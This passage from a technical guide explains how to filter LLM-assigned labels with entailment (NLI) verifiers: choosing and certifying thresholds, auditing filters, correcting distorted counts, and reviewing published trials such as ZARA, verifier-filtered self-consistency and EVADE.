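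**Sending the label to a person** keeps the right labels and corrects the wrong ones. The reviewer in the first column checks 260 labels to find 140 errors, or 1.9 labels per error, compared with 5 when checking at random. At 95% accuracy, the reviewer checks 5.1 labels per error, compared with 20 at random. The filter can therefore help choose which labels to review even when it is too inaccurate to delete labels by itself. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) suggests a similar division of work for descriptions of laboratory tests. The program accepts confident labels that agree with an existing database, sends confident disagreements to a person with the evidence, and sends uncertain labels to specialist curators with the model's reasoning.

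**Asking again** can recover a label if the first-stage model made a random error. Lu and colleagues let models try up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. As the number of attempts grew, the improvement approached the verifier gain. But most texts that need many attempts are hard. If the model is right only 20% of the time on such a text, the formula gives a precision of 0.17/(0.17 + 0.24), or 41%, for the label that finally passes.

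Repeated attempts also favour answers that happen to score well with the verifier. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) set thresholds on single attempts at school maths problems, then used the verifier to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 attempts. For one model, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. A limit of one or two retries seems sensible. The retry prompt also shouldn't describe the previous label as wrong, since it may well have been right.

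Sometimes it helps to keep the label and retry the check with more evidence. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) first compares a scientific claim with the abstract of the cited paper. It uses GPT-5.4 for this step because the model's cautious judgments make it suitable for deciding when to look at passages from the full paper. Similarly, a label filter that has tested only an extract can retry with the whole record.

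**Falling back to another label** is risky without a further test. In the last row of the table, switching labels automatically raises accuracy from 80% to 82% in one case but lowers it from 95% to 84% in the other. With more than two labels, the program can run the text-to-label check on the alternatives and adopt one only if it clearly passes.

The program can apply its threshold to a **combined score** rather than to the entailment score alone. A small classifier can compute the combined score from the entailment score and the first-stage model's confidence, as Chen and colleagues' classifier did.

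### Choosing a threshold on labelled data

To set a threshold, the user needs a sample of the first-stage model's actual predictions that a person has marked right or wrong. The program computes an entailment score for every label in the sample and counts how many right and wrong labels would pass at each possible threshold. The next table is an invented example with 800 right and 200 wrong labels. The last two columns give a weighted total of the mistakes, in which each right label that the filter rejects counts as 1.

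| Threshold | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Precision | Coverage | Cost if a wrong label costs 1 | Cost if a wrong label costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80.0% | 100% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.20 | 760 | 110 | 87.4% | 87% | 150 | 590 |
| 0.50 | 680 | 60 | 91.9% | 74% | 180 | 420 |
| 0.80 | 520 | 24 | 95.6% | 54% | 304 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 320 | 10 | 97.0% | 33% | 490 | 530 |

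The best threshold is 0.20 if rejecting a right label is as bad as accepting a wrong one, and 0.80 if accepting a wrong label is five times as bad. The program should reject a range of scores if the share of wrong labels in it is above $C_r/(C_r + C_w)$, where $C_r$ is the weight given to rejecting a right label and $C_w$ is the weight given to accepting a wrong one. Between 0.50 and 0.80 there are 160 right and 36 wrong labels, so 18% are wrong. The program should therefore reject this range if accepting a wrong label is five times as bad, since the limit is then 1/6 (about 17%), but accept it if the mistakes are equally bad, since the limit is then 1/2.

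The threshold that looks best on a sample partly reflects luck, so the user should measure its precision on labelled predictions not used to choose it.

Plotting the error rate among accepted labels against coverage shows all the thresholds at once. *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats precision at a given coverage as the main measure for systems that can decline to answer. With a useful score, the error rate falls as coverage falls, but the curve can also be flat. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check citations, includes a tool that looks up references in databases. The tool wrongly flagged 5.1% of all valid references and 5.6% of those it judged, so abstaining did not lower this error rate. If the curve is flat, no threshold will help and the user needs a different score.

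#### Separate thresholds for each class

A single threshold can be too strict for one class and too lenient for another. Chausson and Ross found this with climate claims, and tuned each claim's threshold using a method called probabilistic bisection.

The method first treats every threshold from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the first text a person judges has a score near 0.5. If that text doesn't support the claim, the threshold is probably higher. The method assumes that each answer points in the right direction 70% of the time, so it now places 70% of the probability above 0.5 and 30% below. The point that splits the probability in half is now about 0.64, so the next text has a score near that.

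The stability of the thresholds depends on the data. Chausson and Ross ran the method on three separate parts of their climate data. The highest and lowest thresholds for a claim differed by 0.07 on average when all three runs narrowed the range sufficiently, but by 0.16 when all three ran out of suitable texts, and in one case by 0.28. The method also looks for the point that best separates supported from unsupported texts, which implicitly treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. A user who considers one kind more serious would have to move the threshold afterwards.

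*The Insight-Inference Loop* (2025) similarly combines NLI with threshold tuning, for social scientists without machine-learning expertise. When a class has only a few labelled examples, sharing a threshold with similar classes is probably safer than fitting one to those examples.

### Methods that guarantee a target accuracy

A threshold chosen on a sample can miss its target on new data. If 22 accepted labels in a sample are all right, the true error rate could still be 10%, because labels with that error rate produce 22 right ones in a row about 10% of the time (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). In general, to show with confidence 1 − δ that the error rate is at most α, an error-free sample must contain at least

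$$m = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln (1-\alpha)}$$

accepted labels. Trying several thresholds gives luck more chances, and a simple correction divides δ by the number tried. With 20 thresholds, a 10% target and 90% confidence, Balaji calculates a minimum of 51 accepted labels without a single error. A 5% target takes 104. If 5% of the accepted labels in the sample are wrong, confirming a 10% target takes about 195.

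A small sample is often not enough to confirm any threshold. Balaji used between 67 and 158 labelled problems per model and set the target error rate at three quarters of the model's own. For 15 of 21 combinations of model and score, the standard method found a threshold in at most 10% of trials.

The guarantee also counts a trial without a threshold as a success. In a simulation, the error rate exceeded the target in at most 0.3% of all trials, but in one setting it did so in 69% of the few trials that produced a threshold. The excess was usually only 4–12% of the target, so a 10% target would mean an error rate of roughly 10.4–11.2%. Fixing the thresholds in advance and testing them in order, starting where the sample is large enough to pass, raised average coverage from 5% to 16%.

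Other methods make different promises:

- **A limit on the average error rate of accepted labels.** Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, compare the scores of new labels with those of known wrong ones. Suppose 39 of 199 checked labels are wrong, so the method expects about 200 wrong labels in a batch of 1,000. If 600 labels exceed a cut-off that only 15% of wrong labels exceed, about 30 of the 600 should be wrong, which meets a 5% target. On hard maths problems with that target, the error rate was 4.72%, compared with 11.32% for another method. The guarantee applies to the average over many batches, so a single batch can exceed it.
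- **A limit on right labels lost.** *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) needs only correct examples. Applied to entailment scores, its rule would take 100 right labels and set the threshold at the 95th highest score, which gives 90% confidence that the filter rejects at most 10% of right labels. This doesn't limit *f*. In a test on competition maths with a 5% limit, one verifier rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and another rejected none.
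- **An accuracy target for the whole collection.** Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026), in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, use a cheap model where they can and send uncertain documents to an LLM. They add a safety margin mainly to score ranges with few labelled examples, which avoids unnecessary LLM calls elsewhere. Their system met a 90% target on 95% of queries, but "accuracy" there means agreement with the LLM, which can itself be wrong.
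- **A limit on the share of errors that escape review.** Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, send every label below the threshold to a person and spot-check some of the rest. At a spot-check rate of 5%, each error found this way stands for about 20, so it raises the threshold sharply. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly.

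The method of Gibbs and colleagues doesn't assume that future data will resemble past data, which makes it attractive for a continuing stream of records. But its guarantee applies to the share of errors that escape the filter, pooled over many runs, so a single run can miss the target by more than the pooled share does. The guarantee also takes time to become useful. With a step size of 0.01 and a 5% spot-check rate, it ensures that the pooled share is within one percentage point of the target only once the runs average 12,000 errors each.

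The other three depend on labelled examples that resemble the records the filter will receive. Balaji applied thresholds set on maths problems to other tasks. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. A threshold set on last year's customer records may fail in the same way if a new product brings complaints that are harder to classify.

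### A protocol for testing the filter

The user should fix the prompts, hypotheses and threshold before the final test and use records that didn't help to set them.

1. **Audit accepted and rejected labels blind.** Mix both groups and have people label the texts from the written guidelines, without seeing the model's label, its reason or the verifier's verdict. Let them judge the reasons afterwards.
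2. **Report coverage by class.** List precision as well, and the number of audited labels behind each figure.
3. **Swap in wrong labels.** Give each text a plausible wrong label, such as the first-stage model's second choice, and rerun the text-to-label check. Most of these pairs should fail.
4. **Swap in reasons from other records.** With a reason from a record that has the same label, the text-to-reason check should fail and the reason-to-label check should still pass. A reason from a record with a different label should usually fail both.
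5. **Remove the reason.** Run the reason-to-label check with an empty premise, which should give a low score. Also compare the full filter with a text-to-label check, since the reason may add nothing, especially if it merely repeats the label.
6. **Compare with a confidence threshold at equal coverage.** If the filter rejects 260 of 1,000 labels, reject the 260 on which the first-stage model was least confident and count the errors that remain. If the model provides no usable confidence, use its agreement across repeated runs.

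The swaps take little effort because the program already knows the expected result. They can expose a broken filter, but they don't measure *f*, because artificial errors are often easier to catch than the first-stage model's real errors. The comparison in the last step matters most for deciding whether to use NLI. A filter that raises precision from 80% to 92% is of little use if a confidence threshold does the same without a second model.

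An audit with equal numbers of accepted and rejected items needs reweighting to match the filter's acceptance rate in normal use. In *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026), researchers checked the decisions of an LLM that filtered facts extracted from documents. Of 120 rejected facts, 51 were valid, and of 120 accepted facts, 8 were bad. The filter therefore caught 69 of the 77 bad facts in this balanced sample, or 89.6%. If it accepted 900 of every 1,000 facts in normal use, then at the same rates it would accept 60 bad facts and reject 57.5, catching only 49% of them.

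To avoid this mistake, let $A$ and $R$ be the numbers of labels the filter accepts and rejects in normal use, and let $a$ and $r$ be the shares of wrong labels that the audit finds in each group. Then

$$f = \frac{Aa}{Aa + Rr}.$$

Replacing $a$ and $r$ with $1-a$ and $1-r$ gives *s*.

#### How many labels to audit

Only wrong labels contain information about *f*, and an accurate first-stage model produces few of them. For a 95% confidence interval of ±*d*, the number of wrong labels needed is about

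$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, f(1-f)}{d^2}.$$

The table assumes that *f* is about 0.30 and that the user audits a random sample of all predictions.

| Margin of error for *f* | Wrong labels needed | Audited labels if 80% are right | Audited labels if 95% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 81 | 405 | 1,620 |
| ±5 points | 323 | 1,615 | 6,460 |

A margin of ±10 points on *f* is often enough. In the 80% example, precision falls from 94.4% to 89.5% as *f* rises from 0.20 to 0.40. At 95% accuracy, precision barely changes over that range, and the break-even cost ratio ranges from 3.6 to 4.8. But an audit of 100 labels at 95% accuracy would find only about five wrong ones, too few to estimate *f*. Auditing extra rejected labels doesn't solve this, because the wrong labels among the accepted ones are the hardest to find. Even with the best split between accepted and rejected labels, the user would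 need to audit nearly 1,500 labels to get that margin.

Auditors' mistakes matter more when errors are rare. Suppose auditors mark 2% of correct labels as wrong. In the 95% example, this adds 19 false errors to the 50 real ones, and the verifier passes about 16 of the 19. The estimate of *f* rises from 30% to 45%. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) reports a related problem in a test of whether a filter for images of construction workers removed rare poses. Noise in the audit labels undermined the simplest version of the test, so the conclusion needed support from other measurements. A second person should therefore check every label that an auditor marks as wrong, along with a sample of the rest.

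Auditing in batches can save work, since the user can stop once the estimate is precise enough. But ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if the user keeps checking them to decide when to stop. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals for averages, and these stay valid however often the user checks them.

### How filtering distorts counts and training data

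A filter can improve every class's precision and still distort estimates of how common each class is. Suppose the first-stage model correctly labels 300 records "refund problem" and 100 "false statement". The verifier passes 95% of the refund labels, which the texts state outright, but only 60% of the false-statement labels, which require inference. This leaves 285 refund problems and 60 false statements, so the share of false statements falls from 25% to 17% even though all the remaining labels are correct.

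If the user only needs the total for a class, a standard correction can recover it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which here applies to the first-stage model and filter together. If $p$ is the share of records that end up with the label, $q_1$ the share of true cases that receive it and $q_0$ the share of other records that don't, the true share is

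$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the report's first worked example, the filter kept 330 correct labels and 43 wrong ones for 500 false statements. If the log contains 10,000 records, $p$ is 0.0373, $q_1$ is 0.66 and $q_0$ is 0.9955. The formula gives 5%, or 500 records.

The result is sensitive to small errors in $q_0$, especially when the class is rare. If an audit put $q_0$ at 0.991, the estimate would fall to about 435. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when one item in 1,000 belongs to a class, wrongly labelling 0.1% of the others makes about half of the detected cases false positives. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying error rates measured on one model's output to another's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence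 interval that reflects uncertainty in the error rates.

The correction gives only a total, so it can't show, for example, whether false statements are more common in long conversations. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes methods for such analyses that combine model labels with human ones. These methods require every record to have a known, nonzero chance of human review. If people check one record in ten at random, each correction they make counts for ten records. An audit of only the accepted labels doesn't meet this requirement, because rejected records have no chance of review.

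A new classifier trained on the labels that pass the filter gets too many explicit, easy examples, and the errors left in its training data are disproportionately ones that both models made. It may learn these shared errors as part of the definition. It may also look better than it is if the test set went through the same filter.

Two studies of filters based on a model's confidence show similar losses. *AutoMalDesc* (2025) used an LLM to label malicious scripts and found that stricter confidence cut-offs removed up to about 35% of the samples and made the remaining malware less varied. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) trained a RoBERTa classifier on LLM labels after removing the most uncertain ones. The classifier reached 71.1% accuracy on political manifestos, compared with 83.6% when trained on correct labels. On film reviews the difference was only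 0.6 points, so the damage depends heavily on the task.

A verifier helps more if it has information that the first-stage model lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own filtered output. Filtering improved the generator when it started with few real images and the verifier was trained on many more. When the generator started with all 60,000 available images, filtering only stopped it from getting worse.

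A user can look for these distortions by comparing the records that pass the filter with a random sample from the same source. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) did this with 900 Reddit comments that GPT-4o had pre-selected and 900 random ones, using a separate NLI model's confidence to measure how easy each comment was to classify. The pre-selected comments were easier by a negligible 0.13 standard deviations. Losing a small group may barely change the average, so the comparison should also cover class, length and source. If a group is missing from a training set, human-labelled examples from the rejected records are the natural replacement.

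## Trials that filter predictions by their stated reasons

Few researchers have run a reason-to-label check on a finished set of labels and counted the errors that remained. Most have used such checks to choose training examples or pick among several sampled answers. These trials still measure how well support for the reason predicts a right answer, but many of their baselines had less data or computing power than the filter.

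### Retraining a small model on its best-supported answers

Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, wanted to improve small models that give a reason with each answer. They had only 48 labelled examples for each training run. They therefore let the model answer unlabelled questions, used NLI to pick out answers with good reasons, and trained the model again with those added. The models were three sizes of UnifiedQA, with between 200 million and 2.7 billion parameters. There were four tasks:

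- ComVE: choose the more nonsensical of two sentences.
- SBIC: decide whether a post is offensive.
- e-SNLI: decide how a premise and a hypothesis are related.
- ECQA: answer a common-sense question with five options.

The method works only if answers with plausible reasons tend to be correct, so the researchers first tested this with human annotators. For each task, the annotators read 350 of the largest model's predictions and judged whether the reason justified the answer.

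| Task | Right answers when the reason was plausible | Right answers when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| SBIC | 91.8% | 56.4% |
| e-SNLI | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| ECQA | 77.2% | 47.6% |

The gap was widest for offensiveness. If the sample was as accurate as the model was overall (71.7%), people found about 43% of the reasons plausible, and keeping only the answers with plausible reasons would remove 25 wrong answers and 32 right ones out of every 100. On e-SNLI the gap was only five points, so even a filter that copied the annotators' judgements perfectly would work poorly. The annotators also agreed least on e-SNLI, with a kappa of 0.36.

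These figures may overstate how well the check works. The annotators saw the question as well as the reason, and someone who notices that an answer is wrong will probably be less willing to call its reason plausible. A verifier that sees only the reason and the label can't check the answer against the question.

#### Four tasks, four different checks

The researchers wrote a conversion into premise and hypothesis for each task.

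| Task | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | The reason | The sentence the model called nonsensical | Contradiction |
| SBIC | The post | "The post is [answer] because [reason]" | Entailment |
| e-SNLI | The original premise plus the reason | The original hypothesis | Whichever relation the model chose |
| ECQA | "Because [reason]" | "The answer of the question [question] is [choice]" | Entailment |

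Only the ComVE and ECQA conversions check the stated reason against the label. The ComVE conversion requires a contradiction because a good reason, such as "you can't drive a computer", should conflict with the nonsensical sentence, "I drove my computer to the gas station."

The offensiveness conversion puts the reason in the hypothesis, so it tests whether the post supports the label and the reason together. An invented reason should fail this test, but a true, irrelevant one might pass because the post supports both the label and the reason. To reject it, the verifier would have to detect that the reason doesn't justify the label. The 91.8% and 56.4% in the first table therefore apply to a different test from the one the program ran.

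On e-SNLI, the reason becomes part of the premise, so the verifier treats it as true. If the model invents the reason "the woman is wearing black", the hypothesis "a woman is wearing black" will pass regardless of what the original caption described.

#### The verifier and the retraining loop

The verifier averaged the scores of three NLI models, versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BART trained on MultiNLI. To set the threshold, the researchers scored the training examples, whose reasons should all be plausible, and raised the threshold until just before the largest drop in the number that passed. This gave 0.8 for offensiveness and 0.9 for the other tasks. The method doesn't require judging whether predictions are right or wrong, but it doesn't show how many bad reasons will pass.

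Each run then had five steps:

1. Train a model on the 48 labelled examples.
2. Have it answer 350 unlabelled inputs and give reasons.
3. Convert each prediction into an NLI pair and score it.
4. Add the predictions above the threshold to the 48 examples, dropping some from the commoner classes to keep the labels balanced.
5. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the larger set.

The next table gives accuracy before and after the second round of training, averaged over 60 runs.

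| Task | 200 million parameters | 770 million | 2.7 billion | Predictions added per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 67.3 → 74.1 | 81.3 → 87.2 | 89.0 → 93.7 | 109–192 |
| SBIC | 67.5 → 72.9 | 71.1 → 74.7 | 71.7 → 76.1 | 108–114 |
| e-SNLI | 75.0 → 78.0 | 84.8 → 86.0 | 87.4 → 89.5 | 98–129 |
| ECQA | 41.4 → 39.5 | 57.2 → 57.6 | 65.9 → 70.0 | 13–48 |

Ten of the twelve changes are clear improvements. The smallest model lost 1.9 points on ECQA, and the middle one gained a negligible 0.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller models forgot common-sense knowledge during the second round of training. Those models also had few examples to learn from, since only about 13 of their 350 predictions passed the filter.

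The baseline trained once on 48 examples, while ZARA trained twice and usually finished with about three times as many. Some of the gain might have come from retraining on the model's predictions, however they were chosen. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to compare ZARA with a model retrained on the same number of randomly chosen predictions.

The trial compared the accuracy of the selected predictions with that of equally large random samples, which is fair because coverage is equal. The selected predictions were more accurate for every task and model size, and the predictions with the lowest scores were the least accurate. This is good evidence that the NLI score separates right answers from wrong ones, but the trial didn't test whether it does so better than the model's own confidence.

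Some of the e-SNLI gain may also have come from the verifier's training. Its three models had learned the same task from hundreds of thousands of MultiNLI pairs, while the model it checked had 48 examples. A user whose labels have nothing to do with NLI can't expect the same benefit.

### Keeping the best-supported samples before a vote

In a method called self-consistency, a model answers a question many times, with different reasoning each time, and returns the most common answer. But every answer gets an equal vote, even if its reasoning is poor. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, trained a verifier to remove poorly supported answers before the vote.

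#### The benchmark and the trained verifier

They first assembled ten datasets to test verifiers on premises of several sentences. Three were NLI collections, five were sets of questions about a passage, and two paired human-written reasons with the statements they explained. They labeled every pair "support" or "not support", merging neutral and contradiction into the second label. On a sample of 100 pairs from each dataset, GPT-4 averaged a macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.75, and people averaged 0.73. GPT-4 was better at combining several facts, and people were slightly better at simple one-step inferences.

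The researchers then trained Flan-T5-xxl, an open model with about 11 billion parameters. Its entailment score compares the probabilities of two possible replies:

$$s(p,h) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

One version learned to classify each pair. Another learned to rank two hypotheses for the same premise, with the better-supported hypothesis $h$ scoring above the weaker one $h'$ by at least a margin $m$. The penalty during training is

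$$\max\{0,\; m - s(p,h) + s(p,h')\}.$$

The paper prints the two scores with their signs reversed, which would reward the wrong order. With a margin of 0.3, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 get no penalty, while 0.6 and 0.5 get a penalty of 0.2. Ranking suits questions whose wrong options are possible but less likely than the right one. On CosmosQA, a set of questions about everyday stories, the ranking version scored 0.83 and the classifying version 0.66.

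On the full benchmark, the ranking version averaged 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the original Flan-T5-xxl and 0.79 for GPT-4. One of the ten scores, for ECQA, was about 0.48 for nearly every model. A model with that score wasn't guessing, because it accepted about 92% of the explanations. The score is low because every ECQA pair in the benchmark is a "support" case, as the researchers used only the explanations of correct answers. If a model wrongly returns even one "not support", its F1 for that verdict is 0 and its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5. A score of 0.48 therefore means an F1 of 0.96 for "support". ECQA shows that the verifiers accept good reasons, but not whether they reject bad ones. Without ECQA, the averages are 0.81 for the ranking version, 0.73 for the original model and 0.83 for GPT-4.

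#### What the filter added to the vote

In the voting experiment, each first-stage model answered every question 40 times. For each sample, a program used the reasoning as the premise and combined the question and answer into a hypothesis. It kept the five samples with the highest entailment scores and took a vote among them. The program ranks samples instead of applying a threshold, but this is still a reason-to-label check, so false reasoning can pass.

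The questions came from CommonsenseQA and from the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The table shows averages across the three.

| First-stage model | Vote of all 40 | Vote of the best five | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 58.6% | 67.0% | 8.5 | 20% |
| Codex | 59.6% | 68.7% | 9.1 | 23% |
| LaMDA | 67.2% | 74.1% | 6.9 | 21% |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 87.3% | 89.0% | 1.7 | 14% |

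The average gain is about 6.6 points, which the paper's abstract gives as 6%. Both methods answered every question and used the same number of samples, but the filter needed 40 extra runs of an 11-billion-parameter verifier for each question. The researchers tried keeping between 3 and 30 samples and found that five worked best on average. They apparently compared these settings on the same questions they used to measure the gain, which may have raised the results slightly.

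The trial's gains are hard to apply to labels, partly because the verifier had trained on ECQA, a set of explanations for CommonsenseQA questions. The gains were largest on CommonsenseQA, where ChatGPT gained 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 on the hard science questions and 0.3 on the easy ones. Using the original Flan-T5-xxl as the verifier gave ChatGPT almost the same total gain, but that model had also seen ECQA in training.

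The hypotheses were also statements of general knowledge, which a verifier can accept based on its training rather than the premise. For weak models such as UL2, the filter may have worked partly because the verifier had learned more facts than the first-stage model. Scoring the same hypotheses with an empty premise would have measured this. General knowledge would help a filter less with private records such as customer logs.

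### Verified votes at equal cost

A more recent trial, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), counts the computation the verifier uses. A maths model with 1.5 billion parameters answered questions from five test sets. The verifier was a process reward model with seven billion parameters, trained on maths solutions to estimate whether each step of the reasoning is correct. It is not an NLI model, but the trial tests the same practical choice between checking a few answers and collecting more unchecked ones.

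In a weighted vote, an answer counts for more if the verifier rates its reasoning highly. The table shows the computation used per question, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Test set | Plain vote, 25 samples (cost 44.6) | Weighted vote, 5 samples (cost 52.0) | Weighted vote, 25 samples (cost 253.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.5% | 78.0% | 80.5% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 38.7% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
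| ScienceQA | 63.4% | 61.5% | 67.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 46.6% | 43.2% | 49.8% |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 56.0% | 51.4% | 56.2% |
| Average | 56.2% | 54.5% | 59.4% |

At roughly equal cost, the plain vote was better on average. Checking did better only on MATH, the test set closest to the verifier's training data. With 25 samples each, the weighted vote scored 3.2 points higher but cost more than five times as much. A plain vote could have used about 140 samples for the same money, but the main comparison doesn't include a plain vote of that size.

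Here the verifier was almost five times as large as the model it checked, whereas a label filter usually uses a small NLI model to check a large language model. Those checks take so little compute that skipping them would free up enough for hardly any extra samples. The result is therefore mainly evidence against using a second large model as the verifier when rerunning the first-stage model takes little compute.

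Fadeeva and colleagues also applied the verifier while the model was still reasoning. Keeping only the partial solutions with the highest step scores averaged 46.0%, below the 47.9% for a single unchecked answer. The search concentrated on solutions that the verifier overrated. Their own method uses the scores less strictly, accepting each proposed step with a probability that depends on whether the step looks correct and the solution seems likely to succeed. It then takes a vote among five finished solutions. This gave 63.1% at a cost of 290.2.

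### Filters for training data that use other scores

Many filters for training data start from labels known to be correct and select for good reasons. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) describes a typical process, in which a program drops every solution with a wrong answer and an LLM then removes those with invented or spurious steps. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) instead filters with a model trained on people's judgements of which explanations are acceptable.

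The extra step is necessary because a right label is weak evidence of a good reason. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) examines reasons for labelling news real or fake. With only two labels, a model is often right by luck, and many reasons for right labels contained useless steps or too little evidence. In reasons for wrong labels, an average of 41.55% of the steps supported the right label.

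In *ABSINSTRUCT*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of filter in one trial. They taught models to judge whether one concept is a valid generalisation of another, as "beverage" is of "coffee". GPT-4 wrote explanations for examples with known labels. A quality filter then gave GPT-4 the question and the explanation, and dropped the example if GPT-4 didn't reach the known label. This resembles a reason-to-label check, although GPT-4 could also use the question. The filter also dropped explanations that didn't mention both concepts.

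The other filter, which the researchers call a plausibility estimator, has nothing to do with entailment. It measures how likely the model in training was to write the response $r$ itself, given the instruction $i$ and input $x$:

$$\text{plausibility} = P(r \mid i, x)^{1/N}$$

$N$ is the response's length in tokens, and the exponent keeps a response from scoring low just because it is long. A false explanation can score well if its wording is familiar.

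With both filters, Llama 2 7B reached a macro-F1 of 67.6. Choosing examples at random instead of by plausibility lowered the score by 2.9 points, and removing the quality filters lowered it by 6.1. The comparisons appear to use the same number of training examples, but they don't account for the computation used in scoring. The larger effect of the quality filters is encouraging for reason-to-label checks, but the trial removed the check for the label and the check for missing concepts together, so either could have produced most of the benefit.

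#### A filter that did worse than none

Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, tested a reason-to-label check on a real labelling task. Qwen3-30B assigned patents to 637 categories and gave reasons, and a much smaller model learned from its output. For one comparison, they had a second LLM rate from 1 to 10 how well each reason fitted its label, and dropped those rated below 5.

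| Training data | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.821 | 0.401 |
| Labels and all reasons | 0.942 | 0.401 |
| Reasons that the second LLM accepted | 0.893 | 0.355 |
| Reasons that passed a combined score | 0.960 | 0.404 |

Filtering by the second LLM's ratings lowered both micro-F1 and macro-F1. Micro-F1 counts every label equally, so common categories dominate it, while macro-F1 gives each category the same weight. One likely cause of the drop is that the filter removed useful examples of rare categories, which had few to begin with.

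The combined score averaged the second LLM's rating with two measures of similarity. One compared several reasons for the same patent, and the other compared the reason with a definition of the category. The paper calls the second measure "class entailment alignment", but it compares the texts' general meaning and doesn't test whether either follows from the other. This measure alone gave a micro-F1 of 0.952, the best of the three components. For long lists of technical categories, a check against the definition may matter more than a judgement based on the category's name.

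All versions trained for the same number of steps but on different amounts of data, and the filtered ones needed extra computation for scoring. The paper's headline improvement of 38.7% in macro-F1 compares a filtered model with three billion parameters to an unfiltered one with 0.6 billion, so it does not isolate the effect of filtering. Between models of equal size, macro-F1 was 0.401 without filtering and 0.404 with it.

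### Finding wrong labels through their explanations

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used explanations to look for errors in human-assigned labels. Its 500 NLI pairs often had more than one acceptable label, which makes mistakes hard to tell from honest disagreement. In an earlier study, four annotators had explained their labels and later reconsidered them. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it.

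In *EVADE*, an LLM writes every explanation it can for each of the three labels, then scores from 0 to 1 how well each explanation supports its label. If all the explanations for a label score below a threshold, the program flags the label as an error.

The first step alone did not help find errors, because an LLM can evidently produce a reason for almost any label. The prompt allowed the models to leave a label unexplained, but they explained nearly all three labels for every pair, while people had explained an average of 1.76. Scores were also too high when a model judged one explanation at a time. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average score fell from 0.85 to 0.65 when the model was also given its explanations for the competing labels. A label filter could use this comparison by asking for the best reason for each of two labels and scoring them together.

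The researchers ranked the human labels by their average scores and examined the 100 most suspicious. Llama 3.3 70B found 31 errors among them when given explanations from all four LLMs in the study. Random selection would find about 15, and Datamaps, a method based on how a model's predictions change during training, found about 24. Each method selected 100 labels, but the Llama method used more compute because it involved writing and scoring about 42 explanations for each pair. Across the whole ranking, this combination of model and prompt was the only one of 12 that beat Datamaps. The smaller models did little better than chance.

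Zuo and colleagues then removed the flagged labels from the human data and trained two small NLI models on the rest to predict how 100 people would divide between the three labels. F1 rose in all 24 tests, including by 5.1 points for RoBERTa with Llama 3.3 70B's flags. But in 23 of the 24, the predicted proportions moved further from people's answers, probably because the filter removed some legitimate minority labels. The researchers did not compare the filter with removing the same number of labels at random, and they used human judgements of the labels to choose the thresholds, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

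### Whether better first-stage models leave less to gain

In Sanyal and colleagues' trial, the gain was 7 to 9 points for the weaker models but only 1.7 for ChatGPT, mostly because ChatGPT made fewer errors. The filter removed 20–23% of the weaker models' errors, and removing the same share of ChatGPT's would have produced a gain of about 2.7 points. The actual gain was a point lower, which suggests that ChatGPT's errors were also harder to catch, perhaps because its wrong answers came with more convincing reasons. That explanation is only a guess, because the trial covered one strong model and three test sets.

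ZARA's results show no such decline. The largest model gained less than the smallest on three tasks, but on ComVE the share of errors removed rose from 21% with the smallest model to 43% with the largest. Larger models may learn more from the added examples, so this trial can't separate the quality of the filter from the ability of the model being trained.

The verifier's fit to the task can matter as much as the first-stage model's accuracy. With 25 samples, Fadeeva and colleagues' weighted vote made 17% fewer errors than a plain vote on MATH, where the first-stage model was most accurate. The reduction was less than 1% on the logic puzzles, where that model was much less accurate.

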